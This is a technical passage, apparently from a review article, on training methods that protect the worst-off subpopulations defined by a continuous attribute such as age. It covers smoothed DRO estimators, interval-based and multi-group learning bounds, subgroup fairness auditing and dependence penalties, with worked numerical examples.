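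The constant L determines how far the smoothing reaches. At L = 0, there is no penalty for moving losses, so every weight is equal and the method reduces to ERM. As L grows without limit, the penalty becomes too large for any losses to be moved, so B goes to zero and only the L^p version of the individual-loss tail remains. A useful value lies in between and reflects how quickly the risk can change with age.

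Duchi and colleagues state the method for a vector X of all the model's inputs. To protect people by age alone, they would set X to age and count the remaining inputs as part of the outcome. The model can still use every input. The weights and distances then involve only age, and r(a) becomes the average loss over everyone aged a. The smoothness assumption on r is also easier to defend, since it applies to one averaged curve. The robustness guarantee now requires that the distribution of people's other characteristics at each age stay the same when the mix of ages shifts.

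### What the rates mean for one attribute and for fifty

The main theorem bounds the worst-share average of the trained model. With high probability it is at most the lowest W_p(α) that any model in the class can reach, plus a small term that depends on ε and an error of order

n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)),

where d is the number of inputs in X. The theorem assumes bounded losses, a bounded range of data, and that both the loss and the conditional risk are Lipschitz with constant L. The choice of p involves a trade-off. A value near 1 brings W_p(α) close to W(α) but makes the error shrink very slowly, while p = 2 gives the fastest rate and the most cautious objective.

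A second result is more favourable but covers only one direction. For a given model, the true norm exceeds its estimate by at most an error that Duchi and colleagues put at order n^(−1/4), whatever the dimension. Showing that the estimate is not too low only requires one smooth function, the best weighting for the true risk curve, to behave on the sample roughly as it does in the population. Showing that it is not too high is harder because the same must hold for every smooth weighting at once, and in high dimensions there are far too many of them.

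| Inputs in X | Error rate of the trained model (p = 2) | Extra data needed to halve it | Extra data needed to halve the one-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm | about 4 times | 16 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times | 16 times |
| 50 | n^(−1/51) | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 16 times |

The first guarantee has no practical use for fifty inputs. Under the one-sided result, a model with a low estimated risk is still unlikely to have a much higher true risk if L is large enough. That result does not guarantee that the estimate is close to the true risk or that training has found a good model.

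The first row needs some care because the theorem requires d to be greater than 1, and its rate depends on the distance between the sample and the population in all variables, including the outcome. Inputs moved into the outcome therefore still count. A model that uses age and twenty other inputs has 22 variables in all, which gives a rate of n^(−1/22) even if the weights depend only on age. This seems to be a weakness of the proof more than of the method. The estimator uses only each person's age and loss, so for a fixed model the relevant distance is in two dimensions. Extending that argument to training would still require a bound that holds for every candidate model.

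### Simulations

Duchi and colleagues tested the estimator on a version of the toy regression with extra inputs that have no effect on the outcome. They trained with α = 30%, although the true minority was 15%, and measured the average risk over the worst-off 5%. With one to ten inputs, the estimator did substantially better than both ERM and the individual-loss tail from about 500 examples. With fifty inputs, it converged more slowly. It did worse than the individual-loss tail at the smallest sample size, 100 examples, but better than both methods from about 1,000. The theorem's rate is thus much too pessimistic here. Duchi and colleagues conjecture that the faster one-sided bound explains the good results.

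The choice of α mattered little in this test. For every share of the population tested, the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an oracle model that minimised the larger of the two groups' losses. The L^p norm probably partly explains this, since training with α = 30% and p = 2 covers groups down to 9% of the population. It may also explain why, of the three approximations mentioned earlier, only the L^p version still performed well when tested on a smaller share than it was trained for, since training it with α = 15% covers groups down to about 2%.

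The results depended more on L, although the estimator outperformed the individual-loss tail over several orders of magnitude. The main comparisons used a value of L/ε tuned on 1,000 held-out examples with a hundred repeated outcomes each, which nobody has when each person is seen once. Tuning on the individual-loss tail of a held-out set would make the method sensitive to noise again, and tuning on bands would again require choosing the cuts.

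### Word similarity, wine and reoffending

The first test on real data also had repeated labels. In the WS353 dataset, 13 people rate how similar two words are on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a quadratic model on 1,989 individual ratings, ignoring which ratings belonged to the same pair, and again tuned L on repeated labels. All methods had low average error. On the worst 5% or so of word pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing. The individual-loss tail cut ERM's error on these pairs by nearly half, and the smoothed estimator cut it further.

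They trained a linear model on 1,500 red wines to predict quality ratings from chemical properties, then tested it on white wines. With α = 15%, the estimator beat both alternatives at every test share, for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300. Because there were no repeated ratings, they measured performance by the tail of individual losses on the white wines. Surprisingly, the method trained directly on that quantity for red wines did worse. However, white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, so the theory does not explain the result.

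The recidivism test is the only one that involves age. Using the COMPAS dataset, the researchers trained linear classifiers with α = 40% to predict whether people convicted of a crime would reoffend. They then split the test data into two groups by each of seven yes-or-no attributes and recorded the error rate of the worse-off group, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. The last two columns show changes from ERM in percentage points.

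| Attribute | ERM error | Individual-loss tail | Smoothed estimator, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The individual-loss tail did worse than ERM on every split, as expected when reoffending is hard to predict and many large losses are due to chance. The smoothed estimator improved six of the seven splits by one to three points, with margins of error of about one point. The exception was the split between young people and everyone else, which had the highest error to begin with. Duchi and colleagues write that the largest reduction, 3%, came from the split between young and old, but their table shows no improvement for "Young" and only 1.1 points for "Old".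 The dataset also codes age as yes-or-no indicators, so the test is weak evidence about age as a continuous attribute. Of these experiments, only the simulation with one input has a single continuous attribute.

### The number of pairs

The estimator has one variable Bᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of examples, so it has a hundred million variables for 10,000 people and a trillion for a million people.

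For a single attribute and p = 2, most of the pairs are unnecessary. If the weights of neighbours in age order never differ by more than the limit, the same is true of people further apart, because the limits between neighbours add up to the limit between distant people. Losses therefore only need to be moved between adjacent ages, which takes n − 1 pairs. This shortcut fails for p below 2, where the limits between neighbours add up to more than the limit between distant people, and it has no equivalent for several attributes at once.

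A further obstacle with neural networks is that they train on small random batches, in which two people who are neighbours in the full dataset rarely appear together. In a batch of 100 people spread evenly over 70 years of age, the typical gap between neighbours is more than eight months, compared with less than a day in a dataset of 100,000. Smoothing within the batch would therefore have to average fewer losses, from people further apart in age. All the experiments above used linear or quadratic models.

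### When something unmeasured matters

So far, subpopulations have differed only in their mix of ages. To cover groups that also differ in an unmeasured variable C, such as income, Duchi and colleagues assume that knowing C would never change the conditional risk by more than δ:

|E[ℓ given A] − E[ℓ given A and C]| ≤ δ.

It follows that any subpopulation chosen by age and C together, with a share of at least α, has an average loss of at most W(α) + δ. If W(10%) is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.25.

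The extended estimator builds the assumption into training by making each weight a smooth function of age plus a remainder of limited size that may also depend on C. In the dual, this adds a penalty for every unit of loss moved, however short the distance. The penalty disappears when δ = 0. As δ grows, moving losses stops being worthwhile even between people of the same age, and the method goes back to minimising the tail of individual losses.

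In a simulation with 2,000 examples, Duchi and colleagues replaced the noise in the toy regression with an unmeasured variable and varied its influence. When the true influence was larger, larger assumed values of δ gave lower worst-case losses. ERM and minimising the tail of individual losses both did worse. The right value of δ, like that of L, cannot be determined from the data.

### A faster rate from a stronger assumption

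A paper from October 2026 replaces smoothness with a linear model. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, uses squared error, which splits the conditional risk into two parts:

r(a) = (mean error at a)² + variance of the error at a.

The method minimises the average variance plus γ times the tail average of the squared mean error, where γ sets how large a shift to guard against. Since the tail average excludes the variance, a group does not gain weight merely because its outcomes are noisy. By contrast, the individual-loss tail gives more weight to people with unlucky outcomes, and the worst-share average can still give more weight to ages at which everyone's outcome is unpredictable. Londschien proves that, under the linear model, the objective equals the worst-share average if the noise is the same at every attribute value and γ = 1.

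For a continuous attribute, a linear regression of the errors on the attribute estimates the mean error at each value. The regression fits one line to the whole sample, so no value has to occur twice. Under regularity conditions, the estimated coefficients converge at the rate n^(−1/2), so halving their estimation error takes four times the data.

However, a straight line cannot represent errors confined to people in their fifties. Also, if centred age is the only term in that regression, the squared mean error is a constant times centred age squared, so its tail average is a fixed multiple of its ordinary average. With evenly spread ages and α = 10%, that multiple is 2.7 (0.903 divided by 0.333, as for the curve a²). Taking the tail average therefore has the same effect as raising γ from 1 to 2.7 in ordinary anchor regression, the older method that Londschien extends. Londschien proves a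 similar equivalence for several attributes with an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, and finds that using the tail then only adds sampling error. The tail average can help only if the regression has more terms, such as a constant, powers of age or indicators for age bands.

Treating each exact age as a category does not work here either. With nₑ people in a category, the square of their average error overstates the square of the true mean error, on average, by the variance of the errors divided by nₑ. If the category has only one person, the estimate is that person's squared error, and the usual correction is undefined because it divides by nₑ − 1, which is zero.

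Londschien also trained boosted trees and a neural network with this objective, though the robustness guarantee covers only the linear model. The models predicted taxi fares in New York, with about six million trips from July 2019 for training and trips from April 2020, during the pandemic, for testing. The attribute was the pickup zone, which has 261 values. For all three models, lowering α and γ together reduced the average risk over the worst-off tenth while keeping the overall average similar. The neural network drew 32 trips from every zone for each batch, which cannot be done with exact ages that occur only once. Londschien leaves tests with continuous attributes to future work.

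## Which infinite collections of groups can still be handled?

Worst-group training can work with infinitely many groups if each group contains a positive share of people and the groups do not vary too freely in shape. The simplest example is all age intervals that contain at least a share α of the population. These intervals overlap, so nobody has to choose the cut-offs that fixed age bands require.

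In the earlier example, ages run evenly from 18 to 90 and the risk peaks at 0.6 at age 70, falling by 0.01 per year on either side. With α = 5%, the worst interval runs from 68.2 to 71.8 and has an average risk of 0.591. This equals the worst-share average W(5%), because the worst-off 5% all fall within one age interval. When they don't, the worst interval has a lower average than W(5%). Suppose two age ranges, each with 2.5% of the population, have an error rate of 30%, and everyone else has 5%. Suppose also that at least 5% of the population lies between the two ranges. W(5%) is then 30%, but no interval with 5% of people averages more than 17.5%. The advantage of using intervals is that their averages can be estimated from a sample with one loss per person, without any smoothness assumption.

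### Why a sample can estimate every interval at once

Whether an infinite collection of groups can be handled depends on how many different subsets of a sample the groups can pick out. Requiring every group to be large is not enough, because Barber and colleagues' impossibility result covers subsets of any shape that contain 10% of the population.

The VC dimension of a collection of sets is the largest number of points from which those sets can pick out every subset. For age intervals it is 2. An interval can contain both, either or neither of two people of different ages, but with three people aged 30, 50 and 70, it cannot contain the youngest and oldest without the middle one. The same holds for any three ages. Unions of any number of intervals can pick out every subset of any number of distinct ages, so their VC dimension is infinite.

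A family with VC dimension d can pick out at most about n^d subsets of n people. For intervals the exact number is n(n + 1)/2 + 1, or about 50 million for 10,000 people, while the number of all possible subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Error bounds that cover many groups at once grow with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 18 for intervals and 6,900 for all subsets.

To derive a bound for intervals, pick two people from the sample and consider the interval between their ages. Given those two ages, the other people who fall between them are independent random draws from that part of the population. If there are k of them and losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that their average loss is off by more than t to 2e^(−2kt²). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people. Allowing each pair an equal part of a total failure probability of 5% gives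 a margin of

√( log(20n(n − 1)) / (2k) )

that holds for all the intervals at once. With 10,000 people, an interval with 5% of the sample has k = 500.

| People in the interval | Margin for one interval fixed in advance | Margin for all intervals at once |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.146 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.046 |

Covering 50 million intervals instead of one makes the margin only 2.4 times as wide. If the highest observed average among intervals with at least 500 people is 0.30, then with 95% confidence none of these intervals has a true average above 0.446. This bound holds for any risk curve, including one with jumps, so it also holds for the earlier population with a billion slivers, where a random tenth of the slivers have risk 1 and the rest have risk 0. An interval with 5% of people contains 50 million slivers, so its average is almost exactly 0.1.

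With several attributes, the natural groups are boxes, which combine an interval for each attribute. Boxes over d attributes have VC dimension 2d. With four attributes, the same argument gives a margin of about 0.28 for a box with 500 people. The floor on group size is the more serious limitation. If the four attributes are independent and evenly spread, a box with equal sides that contains 5% of the population covers 47% of each attribute's range, so only very broad groups qualify.

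Training requires the bound to hold for every candidate model as well as every group. Tosh and Hsu (2021) prove such a bound in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. If the VC dimension of the groups and a similar measure for the losses are both at most d, the error for a group with n_g people in the sample is of order √((d log n + log(1/δ))/n_g), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem covers infinite families directly, but its constants are so large that the margin for an interval with 500 of 10,000 people is above 1.

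### Subgroup fairness

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, start from a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, yet it rejects every black woman. To rule this out, they choose a family of groups based on protected attributes and require, for every group g,

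share of g × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ.

The rate can be the share of positive decisions or the false positive rate, in which case the share of g counts only members whose true label is negative. With γ = 0.01, the rate in a group with 20% of the population can differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points, and the rate in a group with 5% can differ by 20. The rate in a group with 1% can differ by any amount, so the group has no protection. The number of examples needed to estimate the product of group share and rate difference to within ε, for every classifier and group, grows as the sum of the VC dimensions of the classifiers and the groups, divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors. This bound also covers infinite families of groups with finite VC dimension, such as age intervals.

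The family of groups must be limited in some way because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

For age intervals, checking a classifier is easy. The product above is the absolute value of a sum, divided by n, in which each group member contributes their decision minus the overall rate. An auditor can sort people by age and then find the consecutive run with the largest or smallest sum in a single pass. For richer families, the search can be intractable. A group that receives unusually many positive decisions also gives a rule for guessing the decisions from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues use this link to prove that auditing is as hard as finding a rule in the family that does slightly better than chance. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this for conjunctions of yes-or-no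 attributes or for linear threshold rules. Heuristics may still work on real data, but failing to find an unfair group does not prove that there is none.

Their training method is a game between a Learner and an Auditor, which repeats these steps:

1. The Learner chooses a classifier with low error plus low total penalties from earlier rounds, after adding random noise to the costs.
2. The Auditor finds the group with the largest violation and puts a penalty of fixed size on it, or no penalty if every group meets the requirement.
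3. The new penalty changes the cost of a positive decision for each person with a negative label, depending on group membership, and the next round begins.

The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Both players' tasks are classification problems in which errors are weighted differently for each person. Given exact solvers for these problems, the method takes polynomial time to get within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error any fair mixture can achieve. The family may be infinite, but its groups can split a finite dataset in only finitely many ways, so the game is finite.

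Kearns and colleagues tested a simpler version, which converges only in the limit, on data about communities and crime. It roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by linear threshold rules on 18 protected attributes. Equal rates do not imply low losses, since giving everyone the same decision also makes the rates exactly equal.

### Competing with the best model for each group

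In Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, the requirement concerns losses. Given a benchmark class of models H, a predictor f must satisfy

average loss of f in g ≤ lowest average loss in g of any model in H + ε

for every group g in the family. The best benchmark model can differ from group to group. In the example from the first section, where every model outputs a single number, the best outputs for the two groups are 0 and 1. No single number achieves both, so f has to come from outside H. Such an f always exists when a group's loss is the average of its members' losses, but it may not exist for other measures, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

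Tosh and Hsu give a simple algorithm, called Prepend:

1. Fit one benchmark model to everyone.
2. Search for a group g and a benchmark model h that beats the current predictor on g by at least a set tolerance.
3. If there is such a pair, put a rule at the front of the predictor: for people in g use h, and for everyone else use the previous predictor.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such pair.

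Each new rule lowers the overall training loss by at least the group's share times the tolerance. With a 5% floor on group share, a tolerance of 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.2, that is at least 0.005 per rule, so the algorithm stops after at most 40 rules. A new rule can harm an overlapping group, but the search will find that group again. Unlike a group DRO model, the final predictor has to check each person's group membership.

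This guarantee also limits the worst-group risk. Let h* be the best group DRO model in H. In every group, the best benchmark model does at least as well as h*, so f's worst-group risk is at most ε above that of h*. However, minimising the worst-group risk does not ensure the guarantee. Suppose the best benchmark model for people over 80 errs on 30% of them, while another errs on 5% of people in their thirties. A predictor with a 30% error rate in both groups can have the lowest possible worst-group risk, but it fails the guarantee for people in their thirties. The guarantee also depends heavily on H. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone intending to discriminate could choose a benchmark class with only bad models for a group, or delete the features that define the group.

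Rothblum and Yona prove their learning result for finite families of groups, with a sample size that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Several later results cover infinite families. In the table, s is the group's share of the population, γ is the minimum share, and d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the models and the groups.

| Method | Family of groups | Excess loss in a group, up to constants |
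|---|---|---|
| Prepend | Infinite, with all dimensions at most d | (d log n / (γn_g))^(1/3) |
| Sleeping experts | Finite, with m groups and M models | (log(mM) / n_g)^(1/2) |
| One-inclusion graph | Infinite | (1/s) × ((d_H + d_G log n) / n)^(1/2) |
| One-inclusion graph, when every group has a perfect model | Infinite | (1/s) × (d_H + d_G log n) / n |

The guarantee for Prepend is weak in practice. If d = 2 and the floor is 5%, the bound with its published constants falls below 1 only when the sample reaches about 450 million people. The sleeping-experts method, also from Tosh and Hsu, treats each group-model pair as an expert that gives advice only about members of that group. It has a better rate but covers only finite families. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) extends the method to infinite families by using part of the data to choose a finite set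 of representative groups. For age intervals, these could be intervals between closely spaced quantiles.

The last two rows come from Bergam, Deng and Hsu's *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026). Their method links possible labellings of the data that differ for only one person, and chooses predictions that limit the errors in every group. They measure errors as a share of the whole population, so bounding a group's average error requires dividing by s. The result is useful when perfect models exist. With d_H = 10 and 10,000 people, the expected error in a 5% group fixed in advance is then at most 2%. Without perfect models, dividing by s makes the rate for a 5% group about 4.5 times worse than a rate based on n_g.

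None of these methods is known to be efficient for rich families. Tosh and Hsu leave efficient computation as an open problem. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* that their method, which also covers infinite families when each group has a perfect model, is computationally intractable.

### Comparing predictions instead of losses

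Two groups can have the same average prediction but very different distributions of predictions, so *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions. It uses an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen class. The paper applies this metric to the predictions inside and outside a group, then takes the supremum over a collection of sufficiently large groups. The estimation error has a term of order √(log(n|𝒲|)/n_𝒲), where |𝒲| is the number of groups and n_𝒲 is the size of the smallest group or complement.

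Kim and colleagues' theorem requires a finite collection of groups. A VC argument could plausibly extend it to intervals, but they do not give one, and they code even age as a yes-or-no attribute. The groups they count as "large" can also be very small. In one dataset, 1,994 communities are described by 18 yes-or-no attributes, which form 1,180 nonempty subgroups. The minimum group size that performed best in validation was 0.1%, or about two communities, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for groups of that size.

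### Soft windows

An interval counts everyone inside it equally and everyone outside it not at all. A soft window gives each person a weight that falls gradually with distance from a central age. The average loss in the window around age a is

r_h(a) = Σᵢ K((Aᵢ − a)/h) ℓᵢ / Σᵢ K((Aᵢ − a)/h),

where ℓᵢ is person i's loss, K is a kernel, such as a triangle that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at distance h, and h is the bandwidth. Worst-group training then minimises the largest r_h(a) over all ages.

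Suppose the ages of 10,000 people are evenly spread from 18 to 90 and h is 5 years. Away from the ends of the range, a triangular window gives about the same precision as an unweighted average of 1,040 people. If the risk curve has Lipschitz constant L, the true average in the window centred at a is within Lh/3 of r(a), or 0.017 for L = 0.01 per year. For losses between 0 and 1, moving the centre by a quarter of a year changes this average by at most about 0.05. Ignoring edge effects, the largest average among 145 windows centred half a year apart is therefore within 0.05 of the maximum over all possible centres.

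Group DRO can already use such weights. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace each example's group label with a probability of belonging to each group, because some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. For each group they minimise the maximum of

(1/ñ_g) Σᵢ Qᵢg ℓᵢ + C/√ñ_g,

where Qᵢg is the probability that example i belongs to g and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities. A separate classifier, trained on a small labelled set, supplies the probabilities. On CelebA, the method reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy with group labels for only 988 images. Group DRO with labels for the full training and validation sets reached 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These experiments used finite lists of groups. The formula would also work with kernel weights for a grid of ages, but Ghosal and Li did not test that.

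*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses kernels on a continuous attribute. Its measure is the average over people of |m(A) − m̄|, where m(a) is the average prediction at attribute value a and m̄ is the overall average prediction. The paper gives a mean squared error of order n^(−2/3) when the measure is estimated with bands and n^(−4/5) when it is estimated with kernels. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes about 32 times as much data with bands and 18 times as much with kernels. The kernel estimator's advantage depends on the smoothness of m, since standard theory gives both estimators the n^(−2/3) rate when m is only Lipschitz. These rates also do not apply to the maximum of |m(a) − m̄|, which can be much larger than the average. If a model approves everyone in an age range with 1% of the population and nobody else, the average is only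 about 0.02 but the maximum is 0.99.

### An adversary with few parameters

Intervals and soft windows both restrict the adversary's weights in the game form of group DRO. The adversary maximises E[q(A) × ℓ] by choosing a weight function q(a) that is nonnegative and averages 1 over the population.

Duchi and colleagues' Hölder-smooth weights are one way to restrict q. Parametric DRO instead gives q a formula with parameters ψ, for example

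q(a) = exp(ψ₁a + ψ₂a²) / E[exp(ψ₁A + ψ₂A²)],

and trains the two sets of parameters in turn. One step changes θ to lower the weighted loss, and the next changes ψ to raise it. The slope with respect to ψ₁ is the weighted covariance between age and loss, so q shifts towards older people when they have higher losses. Both steps can use single losses, because q depends only on age. They also work with small random batches, since no step compares pairs of people.

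The choice of formula determines which disparities the adversary can find. Suppose the error rate is 30% between ages 50 and 60 and 5% elsewhere from 20 to 90, and q has only the parameter ψ₁. Any tilt towards older or younger people reduces the weight on people in their fifties, so the adversary's best choice is equal weights, as in ERM. If q also has ψ₂, it can form a bell around age 55, but the bell can become arbitrarily narrow, so the method also needs a limit such as q(a) ≤ 1/α. Under that limit the objective never exceeds W(α), so a low value does not guarantee a low worst-share average. A large neural network for q could find more disparities, but if the data has one person per age, it could also single out people with unlucky outcomes.

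The adversary's problem is usually not concave in ψ, so the adversary may stop at a lower peak of the risk curve instead of the highest. A weighted mixture of fixed soft windows avoids this because the objective is linear in the mixture weights. The standard group DRO algorithm then applies, with one weight per window.

### Adding the worst interval and solving again

Training on all permitted intervals is a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. The task is to minimise t over θ and t, subject to the average loss in every interval being at most t. A standard method, known as an exchange or cutting-plane method, builds up the list of constraints as needed:

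1. Start with a few intervals, such as some broad age bands.
2. Solve group DRO for the current list, and call the resulting worst-group risk v.
3. Search all permitted intervals for the one with the highest average loss under this model, and call that loss u.
4. Stop if u − v is at most a tolerance ε. Otherwise add the interval to the list and return to step 2.

The lowest achievable worst-interval risk is at least v if the permitted intervals include the starting bands, because v is computed using only some of the constraints. It is at most u because the current model achieves u.

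An earlier example had ages spread evenly from 20 to 90, an outcome of 1 for people over 80 and 0 for everyone else, and a single output for everyone. Starting with the groups "under 60" and "60 and over", group DRO outputs 1/3, with v = 0.222. With a floor of 10%, the search finds the over-80s, whose loss is u = 0.444. After they are added, group DRO outputs 1/2. Since v and u are then both 0.25, the method stops after one addition, without having been given the age at which the outcome changes.

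The method always stops if θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, small changes in θ change all the interval averages by uniformly small amounts, and steps 2 and 3 find exact solutions. Whenever the method continues, the current model's loss on the new interval exceeds v by more than ε. Every later model's loss on that interval is at most its own v, which rises towards a limit. Later models therefore cannot stay arbitrarily close to earlier ones, which rules out an endless sequence in a closed and bounded set. On a fixed sample, the method stops simply because each round adds a new interval and the sample distinguishes only finitely many.

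Step 3 is easy for one attribute. With 10,000 people and a floor of 500, there are about 45 million intervals to check, and running totals give each average in one subtraction and one division. Step 2 is manageable when the loss is convex. With a neural network, training may stop at a model that isn't the best for the current list, so v may not be a lower bound. The search still finds the network's worst interval on the sample, but a small gap between u and v no longer shows that the model is close to optimal.

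## What is lost when group DRO is left out or replaced by another method?

The methods described so far all change the training objective to protect some worst-off part of the population. This doesn't help if ERM already gives the lowest possible conditional risk at almost every age, which happens when the class of models is rich enough and age can be determined from the model's inputs.

### When ERM already protects every age

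Let f be the model in the class with the lowest average loss in the population, and suppose that another model g has a lower conditional risk than f at every age in a set B. If the inputs reveal a person's age, a combined model can apply g to people whose age is in B and f to everyone else. Its average loss is lower than f's by the share of people in B times the average gap between the conditional risks of f and g there. If 2% of people are in B and the average gap is 0.1, its average loss is 0.002 lower. No model in the class has a lower average loss than f, so if the class contains the combined model, B must have probability zero.

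So f simultaneously minimises the essential supremum, the worst-share average for every share floor α, and the worst average over age intervals. Its risk may still be high at ages where outcomes are hard to predict, but no other model in the class has lower risk there. The class only needs to allow switching on age intervals, because if f does at least as well as g on average over every interval, it does at least as well at almost every age. A decision tree can switch on an interval with two splits on age.

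Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove the corresponding result for a finite list of groups that do not overlap. They assume that some function in the model class identifies each person's group from the inputs, and that the class contains every model that applies one of its functions to one group and another to everyone else. ERM then achieves the lowest possible training loss in every group, including the worst. If the inputs identify only some people in a group with certainty, ERM matches the group's best model on those people. They also show that the inputs need not reveal the group if the outcome is independent of the group given the inputs and ERM finds the best possible prediction for each input. This last condition also works when groups are defined by exact age.

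The theorem was tested on 36 tabular datasets, with groups such as sex, race and five age classes, and every model received the group as an input. For all five types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, a statistical test supported the claim that ERM's worst-group test accuracy was on average no more than one percentage point below that of models trained for the worst group. With log loss in place of accuracy, logistic regression and decision trees failed the same test. The worst-group algorithm was also sometimes a weak baseline, since it has no convergence guarantee for neural networks and some of the networks it trained had very low accuracy.

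### Where the coincidence breaks down

A model class that is too simple brings back the trade-off between ages. Suppose a is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outcome is exactly a², and the model is a straight line fitted with squared error. ERM gives the line a − 1/6, whose average loss is 0.0056 and whose highest loss, at both ends of the range, is 0.028. Group DRO gives the line a − 1/8, which reduces the highest loss to 0.016, the minimum for any straight line, but raises the average to 0.0073. If the class also includes a squared term, both methods fit the outcome exactly.

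The inputs may also lack information about age that matters for the outcome. Suppose the share of people with an outcome of 1 rises with age from 0.1 to 0.6 and averages 0.3, and the model has to give everyone the same prediction. With squared error, ERM predicts 0.3, and the conditional risk rises from 0.13 for the youngest to 0.33 for the oldest. Minimising the highest risk gives a prediction of 0.5 and a risk of 0.25 at every age, but raises the average risk from 0.21 to 0.25. Leaving out the worst-group objective therefore raises the risk for the oldest people by 0.08.

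The theorem's guarantee covers only training loss. With finite data, a flexible model can drive that loss to zero by memorising the sample, so the guarantee can hold even if the model performs badly on new data.

In practice, training limits such memorisation with a penalty on large parameters, and group DRO can then matter even if the class is rich. Suppose that an age band has its own correction b to the model's predictions, that the average correction its n members need is m, and that training adds a penalty λb² to the sum of squared errors. With weight w on each member, the fitted correction is

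b = m × wn / (wn + λ).

With 20 people and a penalty of λ = 20, ERM (w = 1) makes half the needed correction, and a weight of 9 raises this to 90%. Without the penalty, the weight would cancel out and the band would get the full correction at either weight. This is one reason group DRO made a large difference on Waterbirds only under strong regularisation or early stopping.

### Limiting dependence on age

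Another family of methods limits how strongly a model's predictions depend on the attribute. These methods work with continuous attributes such as age because they can measure dependence even when no age occurs twice in the sample.

Ordinary correlation is too weak a measure, as the earlier example of approval rates at 20, 50 and 80 showed: it can be zero even when predictions depend on age. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation closes this gap by allowing any transformation of the two variables:

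ρ(prediction, age) = the supremum over functions u and v of the correlation between u(prediction) and v(age).

It is 0 only when the prediction and age are independent, and 1 when age determines a prediction that varies. In the approval example, taking v(age) = (age − 50)² exposes the dependence. As Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, describe it, the best-known training method of this kind, from Mary and colleagues in 2019, estimates the maximal correlation with kernel density estimates. These give each observation a smooth bump, so that people of similar ages inform one another. Training then adds a penalty, based on an upper bound on the maximal correlation, to a neural network's loss. If p denotes a density, one bound on the square is

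ρ² ≤ ∫∫ p(prediction, age)² / (p(prediction) × p(age)) − 1,

where the integral runs over all predictions and ages. The right-hand side is zero when the joint density equals the product of the two separate densities, which is the definition of independence.

Störck and colleagues' method changes the data representation instead. It finds the direction in a kernel's feature space that best predicts age, removes that direction from the data, and repeats the search on what remains. Any kernel method can then train on the result. On census data from Montana, this approach with support vector regression generally gave the best trade-offs between error and dependence on age when predicting income. When predicting commuting time, most of the methods they compared, even without a fairness adjustment, did no better than predicting the average commute for everyone, which is always independent of age.

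### Dependence once the outcome is known

Independence rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ by age, and Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, therefore aim for a criterion called separation. It requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. Their method gives a person with attribute a and outcome y the training weight

p(a) × p(y) / p(a, y).

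If 10% of people are old, 20% have the outcome and 6% are both, each old person with the outcome gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.06, or 0.33. After weighting, age and outcome are unrelated. For continuous variables, Xi and Yu replace the three percentages with densities, which they estimate from nearby people or with kernels.

Their proof that the method achieves separation on the training data assumes that the other inputs are independent of age given the outcome. This is a strong assumption. If the outcome is illness, for example, a patient's medical history would have to carry no information about age once we know whether the patient is ill. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, penalise the same kind of dependence directly. They regress the attribute on the outcome and then require the model's features to be independent of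 the residuals.

### Two regressions on age

Invariance methods look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same at every age, because a model built on them may also work at ages outside the training data. Formally, the outcome should be independent of age given the features. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows why the usual methods fail when age is continuous. One of them, REx, penalises the variance of the average loss across groups. Suppose the true variance of the average loss across ages is 0.01, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the average for their age. With 1,000 people per group, noise adds only 0.00009 to the measured variance, but with one person per age it adds 0.09. The penalty then mainly favours features with less noisy losses.

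Lin and colleagues prove that REx can pick the wrong features with constant probability once the number of groups is of the order of the square root of the sample size. In a test on 50,000 coloured digits, they divided two groups into 1,024 smaller ones, and REx's test accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to chance.

Their own method predicts age instead of estimating a separate loss at each age. Training alternates between these steps:

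1. Compute features from the inputs, and predict the outcome from the features.
2. Train a regressor h to predict age from the features alone.
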